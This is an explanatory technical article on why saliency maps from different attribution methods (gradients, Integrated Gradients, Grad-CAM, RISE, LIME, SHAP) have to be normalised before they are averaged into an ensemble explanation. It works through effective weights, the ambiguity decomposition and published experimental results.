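# Normalising saliency maps before combining them into one explanation

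## What is a saliency map, and why combine several of them?

A saliency map, or attribution map, is an array of numbers that scores how much each part of an input contributed to a machine-learning model's output. For an image classifier, the parts are usually pixels, and software draws the scores as a heatmap over the picture. Researchers have devised dozens of ways to compute such maps, and two methods can give very different maps of the same prediction. One response is to merge several maps into a single ensemble map. Because the maps come in different units and ranges, people usually put them on a comparable scale first. This step, called normalisation, determines how much each method counts in the merged map.

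A saliency map can locate the pixels behind a model's mistake. In *RISE*, Petsiuk, Das and Saenko (2018) gave a photograph of several sheep to ResNet50, a widely used image-recognition network, which predicted that the photo also contained a cow. The saliency map for "cow" had its high scores on the one black sheep. The network recognised only the white animals as sheep, perhaps because its training data held few black ones. Each map is specific to a class as well as an image, so the same photograph has a separate map for "sheep". The map shows which pixels influenced the model's prediction, even when that prediction is wrong.

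### Four families of methods

Gradient methods calculate saliency from derivatives. *Deep Inside Convolutional Networks* (Simonyan, Vedaldi and Zisserman, 2013) defined a pixel's saliency as the size of the derivative of the class score with respect to that pixel, which measures how far a tiny change in the pixel would move the score. This takes one backward pass through the network, but the maps look noisy, and the derivative can be close to zero for a feature that matters a great deal. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (Sarpong and Commey, 2026) illustrates the second problem with a one-input model, $f(x) = 1 - e^{-5x}$. Moving $x$ from 0 to 1 raises the output from 0 to 0.993, but the slope at $x = 1$ is only 0.034 because the curve has flattened out. *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks* (Sundararajan, Taly and Yan, 2017) proposed Integrated Gradients, which accumulates gradients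 along a straight path from a baseline input, such as a black image, to the real one. In the one-input example, it recovers the full 0.993. *SmoothGrad* (Smilkov, Thorat and colleagues, 2017) addresses the noisy maps by averaging the gradient maps of many copies of the image, each with a little random noise added.

Class activation maps use the network's internal layers. The original version, in *Learning Deep Features for Discriminative Localization* (2015), projects the class score back onto the last convolutional layer, a late stage of the network that still preserves where things are in the image. *Grad-CAM* (Selvaraju, Cogswell and colleagues, 2016) extends the idea to many more architectures by using gradients to weight that layer's channels. It then sets negative values to zero, so the map shows only regions that count in favour of the class. For the VGG network, the map is a 14 ×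 14 grid stretched to the size of the image, so it marks regions rather than individual pixels.

Perturbation methods treat the model as a black box, changing the image and observing how the output changes. Zeiler and Fergus (2013), in *Visualizing and Understanding Convolutional Networks*, slid a grey square across a photograph of a Pomeranian with a ball. When the square covered the dog's face, the probability of "pomeranian" fell sharply and the network's top label became "tennis ball". The RISE method of Petsiuk and colleagues uses random masks instead, and scores each pixel by the average class score over the masks that left it visible.

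Local surrogate models approximate the network near one image with a model simple enough to read. *Why Should I Trust You?* (Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin, 2016) introduced LIME, which divides the image into superpixels (contiguous patches of similar pixels), greys out random subsets of them, records the network's predictions and fits a linear model to the results. The linear model's coefficients are the scores, one per superpixel. When Google's Inception network mistook an acoustic guitar for an electric one, LIME highlighted the fretboard. KernelSHAP fits the same kind of regression, but weights the samples so that the coefficients are Shapley values, which split credit using a rule from cooperative game theory.

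### Disagreement, and the missing answer key

These methods often give conflicting accounts of one prediction. For *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning*, Krishna, Han and colleagues (2022) interviewed 25 data scientists who use such tools at work. Of these, 22 almost always ran more than one method on a prediction, and 21 had often seen methods disagree. By "disagreement" they meant different top features, a different order among them, or opposite signs. Hardly anyone meant different raw values, because 24 of the 25 thought that these were not comparable across methods, which is a problem for anyone who plans to average them.

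The same team then measured the disagreement. For a ResNet-18 network on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, the rank correlation between Integrated Gradients and SmoothGrad over all pixels was 0.001, or effectively zero. LIME and KernelSHAP, on superpixels, reached 0.90. Some of this gap is probably due to granularity, because a rank correlation over every pixel weights the ordering of thousands of unimportant background pixels as heavily as the ordering of the few that matter. Similarity between methods also explains some of it, since LIME and KernelSHAP are close variants of one procedure. On COMPAS, a dataset that describes criminal defendants using only seven features, Krishna and colleagues found that plain gradients agreed strongly with SmoothGrad, and that Integrated Gradients agreed strongly with Input × Gradient (the gradient multiplied by the input value), but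 that methods from different pairs disagreed.

Newer work on quite different data has the same pattern. In *Brain-Behavior Modeling from Multimodal MRI using Opportunistic Pretraining and Common-Cohort Adaptation* (2026), Integrated Gradients and Input × Gradient correlate at 0.96 or more on models of brain scans, while plain gradient saliency correlates with Integrated Gradients at −0.35 in one configuration. The high correlation doesn't confirm either method, because both multiply by the input and would tend to agree whether or not either is right. Including both in an average therefore more or less counts the same kind of explanation twice.

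There is also no known correct answer to check a saliency map against. Sundararajan and colleagues illustrate this with the function $\min(x_1, x_2)$. When the input changes from the baseline $(0, 0)$ to $(1, 3)$, the output rises from 0 to 1, but it is unclear how much of the rise is due to each variable.

- Along the straight path that Integrated Gradients follows, $x_1$ is always the smaller of the two, so only changes in $x_1$ move the output. It gets all the credit.
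- The Shapley–Shubik method raises one variable at a time and averages over the possible orders. Whichever variable goes up last triggers the whole rise, so each gets one half.

The question has two defensible answers even though everything about this function is known, so the opacity of neural networks is only part of the problem. Sundararajan and colleagues call a preference for either answer "somewhat subjective".

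Human annotations don't settle whether a saliency map is correct either. Petsiuk and colleagues point out that if a network relied on the road to recognise a car, comparing maps with a box drawn around the car would penalise the map that correctly marks the road. A more direct test is to delete the high-scoring pixels and see whether the prediction falls, but the edited image may look like nothing in the training data, and the prediction may fall for that reason alone. Researchers can also build special cases with known answers. For example, Ribeiro and colleagues trained text classifiers that could use at most ten features per example and checked that LIME recovered over 90% of them, but nobody has such a list of features for an ordinary ImageNet network.

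Practitioners mostly improvise when explanations conflict. Krishna and colleagues showed people pairs of conflicting explanations, and in 86% of responses, participants either used an arbitrary rule of thumb, such as choosing a favourite method, or did not know what to do.

### Why merge them?

Rieger and Hansen (2019), in *Aggregating explanation methods for stable and robust explainability*, proposed averaging the explanations from several methods. They assumed that a true explanation exists and that each method estimates it imperfectly. They expected the errors to cancel at least partly in the average, as they do when averaging the predictions of several models.

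There is a serious objection to this. Sarpong and Commey hold that asking which of two methods is correct is usually ill-posed, because each method encodes its own choices about what it means for a feature to be absent and what to compare the input with. A gradient measures the effect of tiny changes, occlusion measures the effect of removing a patch, and the mean of the two maps does not exactly measure either. The $\min$ example supports their view, because it is hard to say what "true" split both methods would be estimating.

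Despite this objection, there is a more modest reason to merge maps, which is that one method can make up for another's defects. Selvaraju and colleagues compared maps of a photograph containing a cat and a dog. Guided Backpropagation, a gradient method that discards negative signals as it works back through the network, showed fine detail but gave nearly the same map for "cat" as for "dog". Grad-CAM separated the two animals but was too coarse to show why the network had chosen "tiger cat" in particular. Multiplying the two maps pixel by pixel produced a map that was confined to the cat and showed its stripes. A merged map can be useful in this way even if there is no hidden true map behind it, as long as someone then tests it as an explanation in its own right.

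Combining methods differs from averaging many runs of one method. SmoothGrad is already an average, typically over some 50 noisy copies of the image (Smilkov and colleagues saw little change beyond that number), and Integrated Gradients is a sum along a path. In *Provably Better Explanations with Optimized Aggregation of Feature Attributions*, Decker, Bhattarai and colleagues (2024) distinguish aggregation within a method from aggregation across methods, which they say has had much less attention. The distinction matters a lot for normalisation because the maps inside a SmoothGrad average come from one formula applied to nearly identical images, so they share a unit and can be averaged as they are, while a gradient map and a LIME map have no common unit. Below, a finished SmoothGrad map counts as one component map, however many runs went into it.

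### The pipeline and its notation

Hryniewska-Guzik, Sawicki and Biecek (2024), in *NormEnsembleXAI*, set out the procedure in a form that fits most of the literature. It has four steps:

1. Compute a component map with each method, all for the same image, model and class.
2. Normalise the component maps.
3. Aggregate them, pixel by pixel, into the ensemble map.
4. Display the ensemble map, or score its quality.

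In their experiments, the first step produced twelve maps per image from a ResNet-18 network. Six came from gradient methods, including plain saliency, Integrated Gradients and Guided Backpropagation. Five came from perturbation methods, among which they count LIME and KernelSHAP. The twelfth came from Noise Tunnel, which adds noise to the input much as SmoothGrad does. Other ensembles are far smaller. *Explainability of CNN Based Classification Models for Acoustic Signal* (2025) scales two maps to between 0 and 1 and then merges them. One is from Grad-CAM and the other is from DeepLIFT, a method that propagates contributions back from a reference input.

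Combining maps pixel by pixel requires them all to share a grid, so a Grad-CAM map has to be stretched first, and every pixel in a LIME superpixel takes that superpixel's score. Drawing the heatmap can also go wrong, because a few pixels often have gradients far above the rest. Smilkov and colleagues found that a heatmap could come out almost entirely black unless they capped the extreme values at about the 99th percentile.

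Write $\phi^{e}_{i,j}$ for the score that component map $e$ gives to pixel $j$ of image $i$, and $\tilde{\phi}^{e}_{i,j}$ for the same score after normalisation. If $E_i$ is the set of component maps for image $i$, the ensemble score of a pixel is

$$\phi^{\mathrm{ens}}_{i,j} = \operatorname*{agg}_{e \in E_i} \tilde{\phi}^{e}_{i,j},$$

where agg stands for one of four functions:

- the mean, $\frac{1}{|E_i|}\sum_{e} \tilde{\phi}^{e}_{i,j}$;
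- the maximum, $\max_{e} \tilde{\phi}^{e}_{i,j}$;
- the minimum, $\min_{e} \tilde{\phi}^{e}_{i,j}$;
- the largest absolute value, $\max_{e} |\tilde{\phi}^{e}_{i,j}|$, which Hryniewska-Guzik and colleagues label max_abs. One can also keep the sign of the winning score; the magnitudes are the same either way.

Suppose three methods give a pixel the normalised scores 0.6, 0.3 and −0.9, where a negative score means evidence against the class. The mean is 0, the same as if all three had found the pixel irrelevant. The maximum is 0.6, the minimum is −0.9, and the largest absolute value is 0.9. If no score is negative, the maximum highlights any pixel that at least one method marks, the minimum highlights only pixels that every method marks, and the largest absolute value equals the maximum. All four are fixed rules that treat every pixel alike. *Fusion-CAM* (2026) criticises existing ensembles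 of activation maps for roughly this reason, and argues that a merging scheme should model where the maps agree and where they don't.

Three properties of the finished map come up often. Faithfulness is how well the map's scores match what happens to the model's output when someone changes or removes the corresponding features. Robustness is how little the map changes when the input changes slightly. Sparseness is how far the map concentrates its scores on a few features. Only faithfulness compares the map with the model's behaviour, so a map can be robust or sparse without explaining anything. For example, a map that is the same for every image is perfectly robust, and one that puts its whole score on a single random pixel is as sparse as a map can be.

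## Why can the raw maps not simply be averaged?

An average of the raw maps would mostly follow whichever map has the largest values. The size of those values has very little to do with how good an explanation the map is. It depends on the method's formula, and often on settings such as the unit for pixel brightness.

### Where each map gets its scale

A gradient is the change in the output per unit of input, so its size depends on the input's unit. Suppose a network accepts brightness values from 0 to 1, and an engineer adds a conversion step so that it accepts 0 to 255 instead. The predictions stay the same, but every gradient shrinks by a factor of 255 because one unit of brightness is now a much smaller step. Standard image preparation also changes the unit. *Poly-CAM* (Englebert, Cornu and De Vleeschouwer, 2022), for example, uses the usual preparation for ImageNet, which includes dividing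 each colour channel by a standard deviation of about 0.23. A gradient with respect to the prepared image is therefore less than a quarter of the size of a gradient with respect to the original 0-to-1 brightness.

Integrated Gradients multiplies the average gradient along its path by the difference between the pixel's value and the baseline, so the input units cancel and the scores are in units of the output. Sundararajan and colleagues prove that the scores add up to the model's output for the image minus its output for the baseline, a property called completeness. If the output is a probability and a black baseline image scores near zero, the whole map adds up to at most about 1. A 224 × 224 image has 50,176 pixels, so the average score is at most about 0.00002.

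The total is different if the output is a logit, the raw class score before the softmax function converts scores into probabilities. Take a classifier with 1,000 classes whose logits are all 0 for the black image. For the real image, one logit rises to 12 and the others stay at 0, so the probability of that class rises from 0.001 to 0.994. The Integrated Gradients scores add up to 12 for the logit but only 0.993 for the probability. Plain gradients differ much more. If only that one logit responds to the pixels, the gradient of the probability at this point is about 165 times smaller than the gradient of the logit, because the softmax curve is nearly flat there.

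Researchers disagree about which output to explain. Simonyan and colleagues used logits because a class's probability can rise when the other classes' scores fall. *Pre or Post-Softmax Scores in Gradient-based Attribution Methods, What is Best?* (2023) favours probabilities, partly because the usual training loss applies to them and not to the logits. An ensemble can easily mix the two, since Grad-CAM normally starts from logits and RISE from probabilities.

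A RISE score is an average of class probabilities, so it lies between 0 and 1. The definition by Petsiuk and colleagues contains no subtraction, although *Fidelity of Ensemble Aggregation for Saliency Map Explanations using Bayesian Optimization Techniques* (Mahlau and Nolde, 2022) describes the scores as probability differences. Because nothing is subtracted, a pixel with no effect scores the average class probability of the masked copies of the image. If that average is 0.30, an irrelevant pixel scores 0.30 and a useful one might score 0.36. Integrated Gradients would give the irrelevant pixel exactly 0.

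Grad-CAM's map is a weighted sum of activation channels, whose values have no upper limit. PolyCAM, the method of Englebert and colleagues, starts from a similar sum and sharpens it with activations from earlier layers, but it gets its channel weights by masking parts of the image and recording how the class probability changes. This makes the scale of its map arbitrary. For example, multiplying the output of the last convolutional layer by ten and dividing the next layer's weights by ten changes none of the network's predictions. The Grad-CAM map also stays the same, because the gradients shrink as the activations grow, but the PolyCAM map becomes ten times larger. Sundararajan and colleagues hold that two networks with identical outputs for all inputs should get identical attributions, and the size of a PolyCAM map fails that requirement.

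LIME's scores are regression coefficients, so their size depends on the fit. In *Using Stratified Sampling to Improve LIME Image Explanations*, Rashid, Amparore and colleagues (2024) explained one photograph of a hyena four times, with 50, 100, 150 and 200 superpixels. The coefficients became very small as the number of superpixels rose. LIME hides each superpixel with a probability of one half, so with 200 superpixels, nearly every sample shows close to half the image. The network's outputs then barely vary, which leaves the regression little variation to fit. The outputs also depend on the colour that replaces the hidden superpixels. For a photograph of an indigo bunting, black filling produced probabilities across the whole range, whereas filling each superpixel with its own mean colour left most of them near the top.

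Rashid and colleagues note that only the ratios among LIME coefficients matter, not their scale. This is fine when reading a single LIME map, but the scale does affect an average of maps from several methods.

Even when two methods agree, their scores can be on very different scales. *What does LIME really see in images?* (2021) showed that, for smooth models, a LIME coefficient resembles the sum of the Integrated Gradients scores over the superpixel. If a 224 × 224 image has 84 superpixels, each contains about 600 pixels, and the LIME map gives every one of those pixels the score of the whole superpixel. The scores in the LIME map would be about 600 times larger than those in the Integrated Gradients map, even though the two explanations are nearly the same.

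### What a change of units leaves in place

Multiplying each map by a suitable factor would deal with the differences in size, but the maps differ in other ways as well.

One reason is that attribution methods use signs differently. Grad-CAM and RISE maps have no negative scores, while gradient and LIME maps do, but with different meanings. A negative gradient means that brightening the pixel would lower the class score. Smilkov and colleagues point out that a dark ball on a bright background would have negative gradients, even though the ball is what the network should be recognising. A negative LIME coefficient means that showing the region lowers the class score, which is evidence against the class. If a gradient map and a LIME map give a pixel opposite signs, averaging them cancels scores that don't contradict each other. *Does Explainability Transfer?* (2026), a benchmark of attribution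 methods, takes the absolute value of every score before rescaling. This prevents the cancellation, but also discards the difference between evidence for and against a class in the maps that had it.

Colour images add another complication, because many methods give each pixel three scores, one per colour channel, that have to be merged. If the scores are 0.03, −0.03 and 0, their mean is 0 but their maximum is 0.03. Tětková, Dreier and colleagues (2025) warn in *Challenges in explaining deep learning models for data with biological variation* that this choice can change what an explanation means, since some merging rules keep only magnitudes.

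Maps also differ in their share of zeros. Mahlau and Nolde's ensemble includes iGOS++, a method that optimises a mask over the image and gives many pixels a score of exactly zero. Multiplying the map by a constant leaves those scores at zero, so the pixels remain unranked relative to each other.

Gradient maps typically have heavy tails, meaning that a few pixels have extreme scores, while Grad-CAM and RISE maps tend to have large areas of high scores. Scaling a gradient map and a Grad-CAM map to the same maximum makes their highest scores equal, but the maps still differ nearly everywhere else, because most pixels in the gradient map are close to zero and many in the Grad-CAM map are not.

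Finally, the maps differ in resolution. Each cell of a stretched 14 × 14 Grad-CAM map covers 256 pixels of a 224 × 224 image, so neighbouring pixels get nearly equal scores, while a gradient map can change sharply from one pixel to the next. *DocXEval* (2026), which evaluates explanations of models that read documents, moves everything to the coarser level. It adds up the fine scores within each group, such as a word or an image patch, and then scales down the larger groups so that they don't look important merely because they have more members. This loses the fine detail, which is often the reason for including a gradient map.

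### Effective weight

The effect of scale on an average can be written down exactly. For a single image, let $\phi^e_j$ be the raw score of pixel $j$ in component map $e$, and let $s_e$ be some measure of that map's scale, such as the standard deviation of its scores. Dividing by it gives $u^e_j = \phi^e_j / s_e$, the same map on a common scale. The raw mean of $n$ maps is then

$$\frac{1}{n}\sum_{e} \phi^e_j \;=\; \frac{1}{n}\sum_{e} s_e\, u^e_j \;=\; \bar{s} \sum_{e} w_e\, u^e_j, \qquad w_e = \frac{s_e}{\sum_{k} s_k}.$$

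Here $\bar{s}$ is the average of the scales, which is the same for every pixel and so doesn't affect their order. The share $w_e$ is the effective weight of map $e$. An equal-weight mean of the raw maps is therefore an unequal mean of the comparable maps, with weights that nobody chose. If one of two maps has a standard deviation 100 times the other's, the effective weights are 99% and 1%.

In an example with eight pixels, map A is a gradient map, map B is an activation map and map C is a sparse map from a local surrogate model.

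| Pixel | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.02 | −0.01 | 0.03 | 0 | −0.02 | 0.01 | 0 | −0.03 |
| B | 0 | 1 | 2 | 5 | 8 | 6 | 2 | 0 |
| C | 0 | 0.01 | 0 | 0.9 | 0.01 | 0 | 0.02 | 0 |
| Raw mean | 0.007 | 0.333 | 0.677 | 1.967 | 2.663 | 2.003 | 0.673 | −0.010 |

The raw mean ranks the pixels in the same order as B, and A and C only break the ties. B ranks pixel 5 first, then 6, then 4, then 3 and 7 tied, then 2, then 1 and 8 tied. In the mean, pixel 3 comes ahead of pixel 7 because A's 0.03 is slightly more than C's 0.02, and pixel 1 comes ahead of pixel 8 because of A alone. Pixel 4 stays third, just behind pixel 6, even though it has 96% of C's total score.

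The standard deviations of the three maps are 0.019, 2.78 and 0.296, so their effective weights in the raw mean are 0.6% for A, 89.8% for B and 9.5% for C. The raw mean has a correlation of 0.995 with B and −0.11 with A, even though A is one of the maps being averaged.

If A's gradients are per step on a 0-to-255 brightness scale, restating them per unit on a 0-to-1 scale multiplies all of A's scores by 255 and raises its effective weight from 0.6% to 61%. Pixel 3 then becomes the most important pixel in the raw mean, and pixel 5 drops from first place to fifth. The network, the image and the three methods have not changed, so it is hard to defend an explanation that changes this much with the unit of brightness.

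The weights also depend on how scale is measured. With the interquartile range (the width of the middle half of the scores) instead of the standard deviation, C's effective weight falls from 9.5% to about 0.3%, which is less than A's. This is because nearly all of C's variation comes from one pixel, which the interquartile range excludes. The standard deviation describes this example better, because that pixel came closer than anything in A to changing B's order. But when scores are distributed so differently across maps, no single number fully captures the maps' relative scale, so people can reasonably disagree about what equal weighting means.

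### The same effect in real ensembles

Mahlau and Nolde averaged seven maps of a ResNet18 network trained on ImageNet without normalising them, and PolyCAM dominated the result. The other six maps were SmoothGrad, Integrated Gradients, Expected Gradients (a combination of the first two), Grad-CAM, iGOS++ and RISE. Their evidence is a visual comparison on an example image, which is weak by itself, but the result is what we would expect from the formulas. PolyCAM's scores are built from activations with no upper limit, whereas SmoothGrad's are usually small values around zero.

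Tětková and colleagues found the same mismatch with photographs of barley grains, in which their networks detected a fungal disease and missing skin. They plotted the distribution of pixel scores for one image under three methods: LIME, Deconvolution (a relative of Guided Backpropagation) and Layer-wise Relevance Propagation, which passes the output score back through the network layer by layer. Each method had its own scale, so they concluded that the maps could not be combined directly.

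They see no such problem in averaging one method's maps across many versions of the same model, provided the method behaves consistently. That is probably right for Integrated Gradients applied to probabilities, because completeness fixes the sum of the attributions. It is less safe for PolyCAM, because two trained copies of a network could make nearly the same predictions with activations of quite different sizes.

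## What does the case for averaging prove, and what does it assume about scale?

Rieger and Hansen justify averaging by proving that the average of several maps is at least as close to the truth as the individual maps are on average. The proof is correct, but it measures closeness by subtracting one score from another, which only makes sense if both scores are in the same unit.

### The decomposition

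Rieger and Hansen assume there is a "true" explanation, a map with the correct score for each pixel. They define a method's error as the mean squared difference between its scores and the true ones.

For a single pixel, let $t$ be the true score, $\phi^1, \dots, \phi^n$ the scores from $n$ component maps, and $m$ the mean of those scores. Each map's distance from the truth splits into two parts:

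$$\phi^e - t = (\phi^e - m) + (m - t).$$

Squaring both sides gives

$$(\phi^e - t)^2 = (\phi^e - m)^2 + 2(\phi^e - m)(m - t) + (m - t)^2.$$

The next step is to average this over the maps. The factor $m - t$ is the same for every map, and the differences $\phi^e - m$ add up to zero because $m$ is the mean. The middle term therefore disappears, leaving

$$\underbrace{\frac{1}{n}\sum_e (\phi^e - t)^2}_{\text{average error of the maps}} = \underbrace{(m - t)^2}_{\text{error of their mean}} + \underbrace{\frac{1}{n}\sum_e (\phi^e - m)^2}_{\text{spread around the mean}}.$$

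The same equation holds after averaging over all pixels and images. The spread can't be negative, so the mean map's error is never larger than the average error of the individual maps. The two errors are equal only if all the maps are identical.

Krogh and Vedelsby proved this in 1994 for ensembles of models that predict numbers. Wood, Mu and colleagues (2023), in *A Unified Theory of Diversity in Ensemble Learning*, warn that people often wrongly cite it as the reason all ensembles work, when it applies only to squared error with predictions combined by arithmetic mean. The maximum, the minimum and the largest absolute value have no such guarantee. For example, if the true score is 0 and two maps give 10 and 1, their squared errors are 100 and 1, which average 50.5, but the maximum is 10, with a squared error of 100.

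### What the guarantee leaves open

The mean of those two scores is 5.5, so its error is 30.25. As the algebra requires, this is lower than the two maps' average error of 50.5, and the difference of 20.25 is the spread of the scores. But the mean's error is still about 30 times that of the better map, so anyone who knew which map was better should use that one alone. The case for averaging is therefore strongest when nobody can tell which method is best, which is common because there is no known correct explanation to check the maps against.

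The mean can beat the best member, but only under certain conditions. Suppose two maps have mean squared errors $E_1$ and $E_2$, where $E_1$ is the smaller, and their errors are unrelated, so that the products of the errors average to zero. The mean map then has an error of $(E_1 + E_2)/4$, which is below $E_1$ only if $E_2$ is less than three times $E_1$. The condition is stricter if the two maps tend to be wrong in the same direction, as is likely for Integrated Gradients and Input × Gradient. In the extreme case, three maps all give a pixel a score of 5 when the truth is 0, so the spread is zero and averaging leaves the squared error at 25.

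The equation also holds for any value of $t$, whether or not that value is correct. In the $\min(x_1, x_2)$ example, Integrated Gradients split the credit as $(1, 0)$ and the Shapley–Shubik method split it as $(0.5, 0.5)$. Their mean is $(0.75, 0.25)$. If $(1, 0)$ is the truth, the errors of the two methods are 0 and 0.25, and the error of the mean is 0.0625. If $(0.5, 0.5)$ is the truth, the two methods' errors swap, and the error of the mean is still 0.0625. In both cases, the error of the mean is half the two methods' average error of 0.125.

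Averaging would reduce the typical error by the same amount if $t$ were a map of random numbers, because the reduction equals the spread, which doesn't involve $t$. The algebra therefore provides no evidence that a true explanation exists. Even after calculating how much averaging improves on the typical member, nobody can calculate how far the mean still is from the truth.

*Accurate Ensembles, Fragile Narratives* (2026) gives an example from credit-risk prediction in which averaging looks hard to justify. LIME and SHAP (the family of Shapley-value methods that includes KernelSHAP) shared 80% of their ten most important features but ranked them differently, and LIME's top feature was eleventh for SHAP. The paper calls an average of two such rankings "an artefact of the normalisation". That is too strong as a general verdict on averaging, since many maps put most features in the same order.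 But when two methods put different features first, the relative scale of their scores can decide which feature comes first in the average.

### The truth needs a unit too

Suppose a pixel's true score is 0.02. One map gives 0.02, and another gives 2 because it expresses the same explanation in a unit 100 times smaller. Their squared errors are 0 and 3.92, and the mean score of 1.01 has a squared error of 0.98. The decomposition still holds, with a spread of 0.98. But this spread comes entirely from the difference in units, and the average is less accurate than the first map.

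Normalising both the maps and the truth removes this problem, but it also changes what counts as an error. Suppose a three-pixel image has the true explanation $(4, 0, 0)$, map P is $(2, 1, 1)$ and map Q is $(8, 0, 0)$. On the raw scores, P is better because its squared errors add up to 6, while Q's add up to 16. Dividing each map and the truth by its own total makes Q better. Q becomes $(1, 0, 0)$, the same as the normalised truth, while P becomes $(0.5, 0.25, 0.25)$, with squared errors that add up to 0.375.

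The right way to compare saliency maps depends on whether the magnitudes of their values are meaningful, as they are for Integrated Gradients but not for LIME. Normalising the maps means choosing to ignore some differences between them, and the guarantee for averaging applies only to the differences that remain. Normalisation is therefore part of the argument for averaging, as well as a practical step before it.

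The algebra also shows what goes wrong when nobody normalises. *Generalized Ambiguity Decomposition for Understanding Ensemble Diversity* (2013) includes a proof of the weighted version, which Decker and colleagues later adapted to attribution maps. For any non-negative weights $w_e$ that add up to 1, and the weighted mean $m_w = \sum_e w_e \phi^e$,

$$(m_w - t)^2 = \sum_e w_e(\phi^e - t)^2 - \sum_e w_e(\phi^e - m_w)^2.$$

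In an average of raw maps, the $w_e$ are the effective weights. If those weights are 99% and 1%, the ensemble's error on the common scale is guaranteed to be at most 99% of the first map's error plus 1% of the second's. This means the ensemble is roughly as good as the first map, or better, which is little reason to compute the second.

### How Rieger and Hansen scaled their maps

For their ImageNet experiments, Rieger and Hansen kept only the positive evidence and scaled each map so that its scores added up to one:

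$$\tilde{\phi}_j = \frac{\max(\phi_j, 0)}{\sum_k \max(\phi_k, 0)}.$$

The eight-pixel example from earlier shows why negative scores are a problem for this kind of scaling. The scores of map A, the gradient map, add up to exactly zero, so dividing by their total is impossible. With the negative scores set to zero, the total is 0.06, and A can be averaged with the activation map B and the sparse map C:

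| Pixel | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.333 | 0 | 0.500 | 0 | 0 | 0.167 | 0 | 0 |
| B | 0 | 0.042 | 0.083 | 0.208 | 0.333 | 0.250 | 0.083 | 0 |
| C | 0 | 0.011 | 0 | 0.957 | 0.011 | 0 | 0.021 | 0 |
| Mean | 0.111 | 0.017 | 0.194 | 0.389 | 0.115 | 0.139 | 0.035 | 0 |

Pixel 4 now ranks first, and pixel 5, which ranked first in the raw mean, is fourth. Changing the unit of brightness no longer affects the result, because the factor of 255 multiplies both A's scores and their total.

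However, equal totals do not produce equal weights. With standard deviation as the measure of scale, the effective weights are now 30% for A, 19% for B and 51% for C. C has the most influence because it puts nearly all of its total on one pixel, while B spreads the same total over six. The difference can be much larger in a real image. A map that spreads its total evenly over half of a 224 × 224 image gives each of those pixels about 0.00004, while one that spreads it evenly over 500 pixels gives each 0.002, 50 times as much.

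Rieger and Hansen scale the maps before averaging them, but Tětková and colleagues mistakenly write that they "simply compute an average without balancing the scales first". Tětková and colleagues cite the paper by its original title, *Aggregating explainability methods for neural networks stabilizes explanations* (2019). Rieger and Hansen posted it in March 2019 and revised it until March 2020, and both the early and the final version include the scaling. The error is surprising because Lars Kai Hansen co-wrote both papers. A fairer criticism would be that scaling the totals leaves sparse maps with more influence than diffuse ones.

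### Dividing by disagreement

Rieger and Hansen call the plain average of the normalised maps AGG-Mean. They also propose AGG-Var, which lowers a pixel's score if the maps disagree about it:

$$\text{AGG-Var}_j = \frac{1}{n}\sum_e \frac{\tilde{\phi}^e_j}{\sigma_j + c}.$$

Here $\sigma_j$ is the standard deviation of the $n$ scores for pixel $j$, and $c$ is a positive constant that prevents division by zero. Suppose three maps all give one pixel a score of 0.3 and give another pixel scores of 0.9, 0 and 0. AGG-Mean scores both pixels at 0.3. The standard deviations are 0 and 0.42, so with $c = 0.1$, AGG-Var scores the first pixel at 3.0 and the second at 0.57. With $c = 10$, the two scores are 0.030 and 0.029, so the disagreement between maps hardly affects the result.

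AGG-Var depends on comparable maps even more than AGG-Mean does. Suppose two maps contain the same explanation, but one uses a unit that makes every score ten times larger. A pixel then has the scores $a$ and $10a$, with a mean of $5.5a$ and a standard deviation of $4.5a$. Wherever $a$ is large compared with $c$, AGG-Var is close to 1.22, so the combined map is nearly flat across the important pixels, even though the two methods agree perfectly. Scaling both maps to the same total first makes the standard deviation zero everywhere, and AGG-Var is then the shared map divided by $c$.

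The balance between the mean and the disagreement also depends on the normalisation. Mahlau and Nolde tested a version of AGG-Var in which a multiplier on the standard deviation controls how much disagreement counts. Because they had standardised their maps, the useful values of the multiplier, from $10^{-10}$ to $10^{-2}$, were far from the original setting. Anyone who changes the normalisation therefore has to tune AGG-Var again. The decomposition doesn't cover AGG-Var, which divides each pixel by a different number and so isn't an arithmetic mean.

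### What the original experiments found

Rieger and Hansen tested the combined maps on five networks trained on ImageNet. Their test replaces whole segments of an image, starting with those the map ranks highest, and measures how far the class probability falls. A higher score means the network relied more on the segments ranked highest. For ResNet101, the best single method scored 77.8 and AGG-Mean scored 81.1. AGG-Var, which adjusts for disagreement between the methods, scored almost the same as AGG-Mean, at 81.2. For ResNet50, AGG-Mean only tied with Guided Backpropagation, at 80.9. The decomposition doesn't guarantee that an average will equal or beat the best single method, so the errors of the different methods probably did cancel to some extent.

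Averaging helped less on MNIST, a collection of small images of handwritten digits. The text and table in the paper's appendix contradict each other on whether the combined maps beat the best single method.

A separate experiment tested how well explanations resist manipulation, where someone slightly alters an image so that its explanation resembles a map they have chosen. The correlation between the explanation and the chosen map rose by 0.74 to 0.82 for the individual methods and by 0.54 for the average. Rieger and Hansen describe aggregate explanations as "much more robust" to attacks, and the difference is considerable, but a rise of 0.54 is still a large change. The protection probably depends on normalisation too, because if one map had an effective weight of 99%, anyone who could manipulate that map could manipulate the average.

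### Later checks

These results come from the 2020 revision, and later experiments have been less favourable. Mahlau and Nolde averaged seven standardised maps for each of 2,000 ImageNet images. Their insertion test starts from random noise and adds the real pixels in order of importance, while the deletion test replaces the pixels with noise in the same order. The average beat all seven of its members on insertion. Integrated Gradients, Expected Gradients and iGOS++ beat it on deletion, although all three did much worse on insertion.

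Mahlau and Nolde also built the ensemble one map at a time, starting with the best. The insertion score fell when they added the fourth, fifth and seventh maps, and the deletion score was best with only two maps. This fits the example with the scores 10 and 1, in which a weak map pulls the average away from a strong one. But the losses were small, and finding the best subset requires testing every method first.

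They found little benefit from AGG-Var. Its insertion score on ImageNet was 0.3819, against 0.3808 for the plain average, and on a dataset of German traffic signs it scored 0.6739 against 0.6740. Subtracting half the standard deviation from the mean, instead of dividing by it, did slightly better, scoring 0.3896 on ImageNet and 0.6798 on traffic signs. Disagreement between maps may therefore contain a little useful information.

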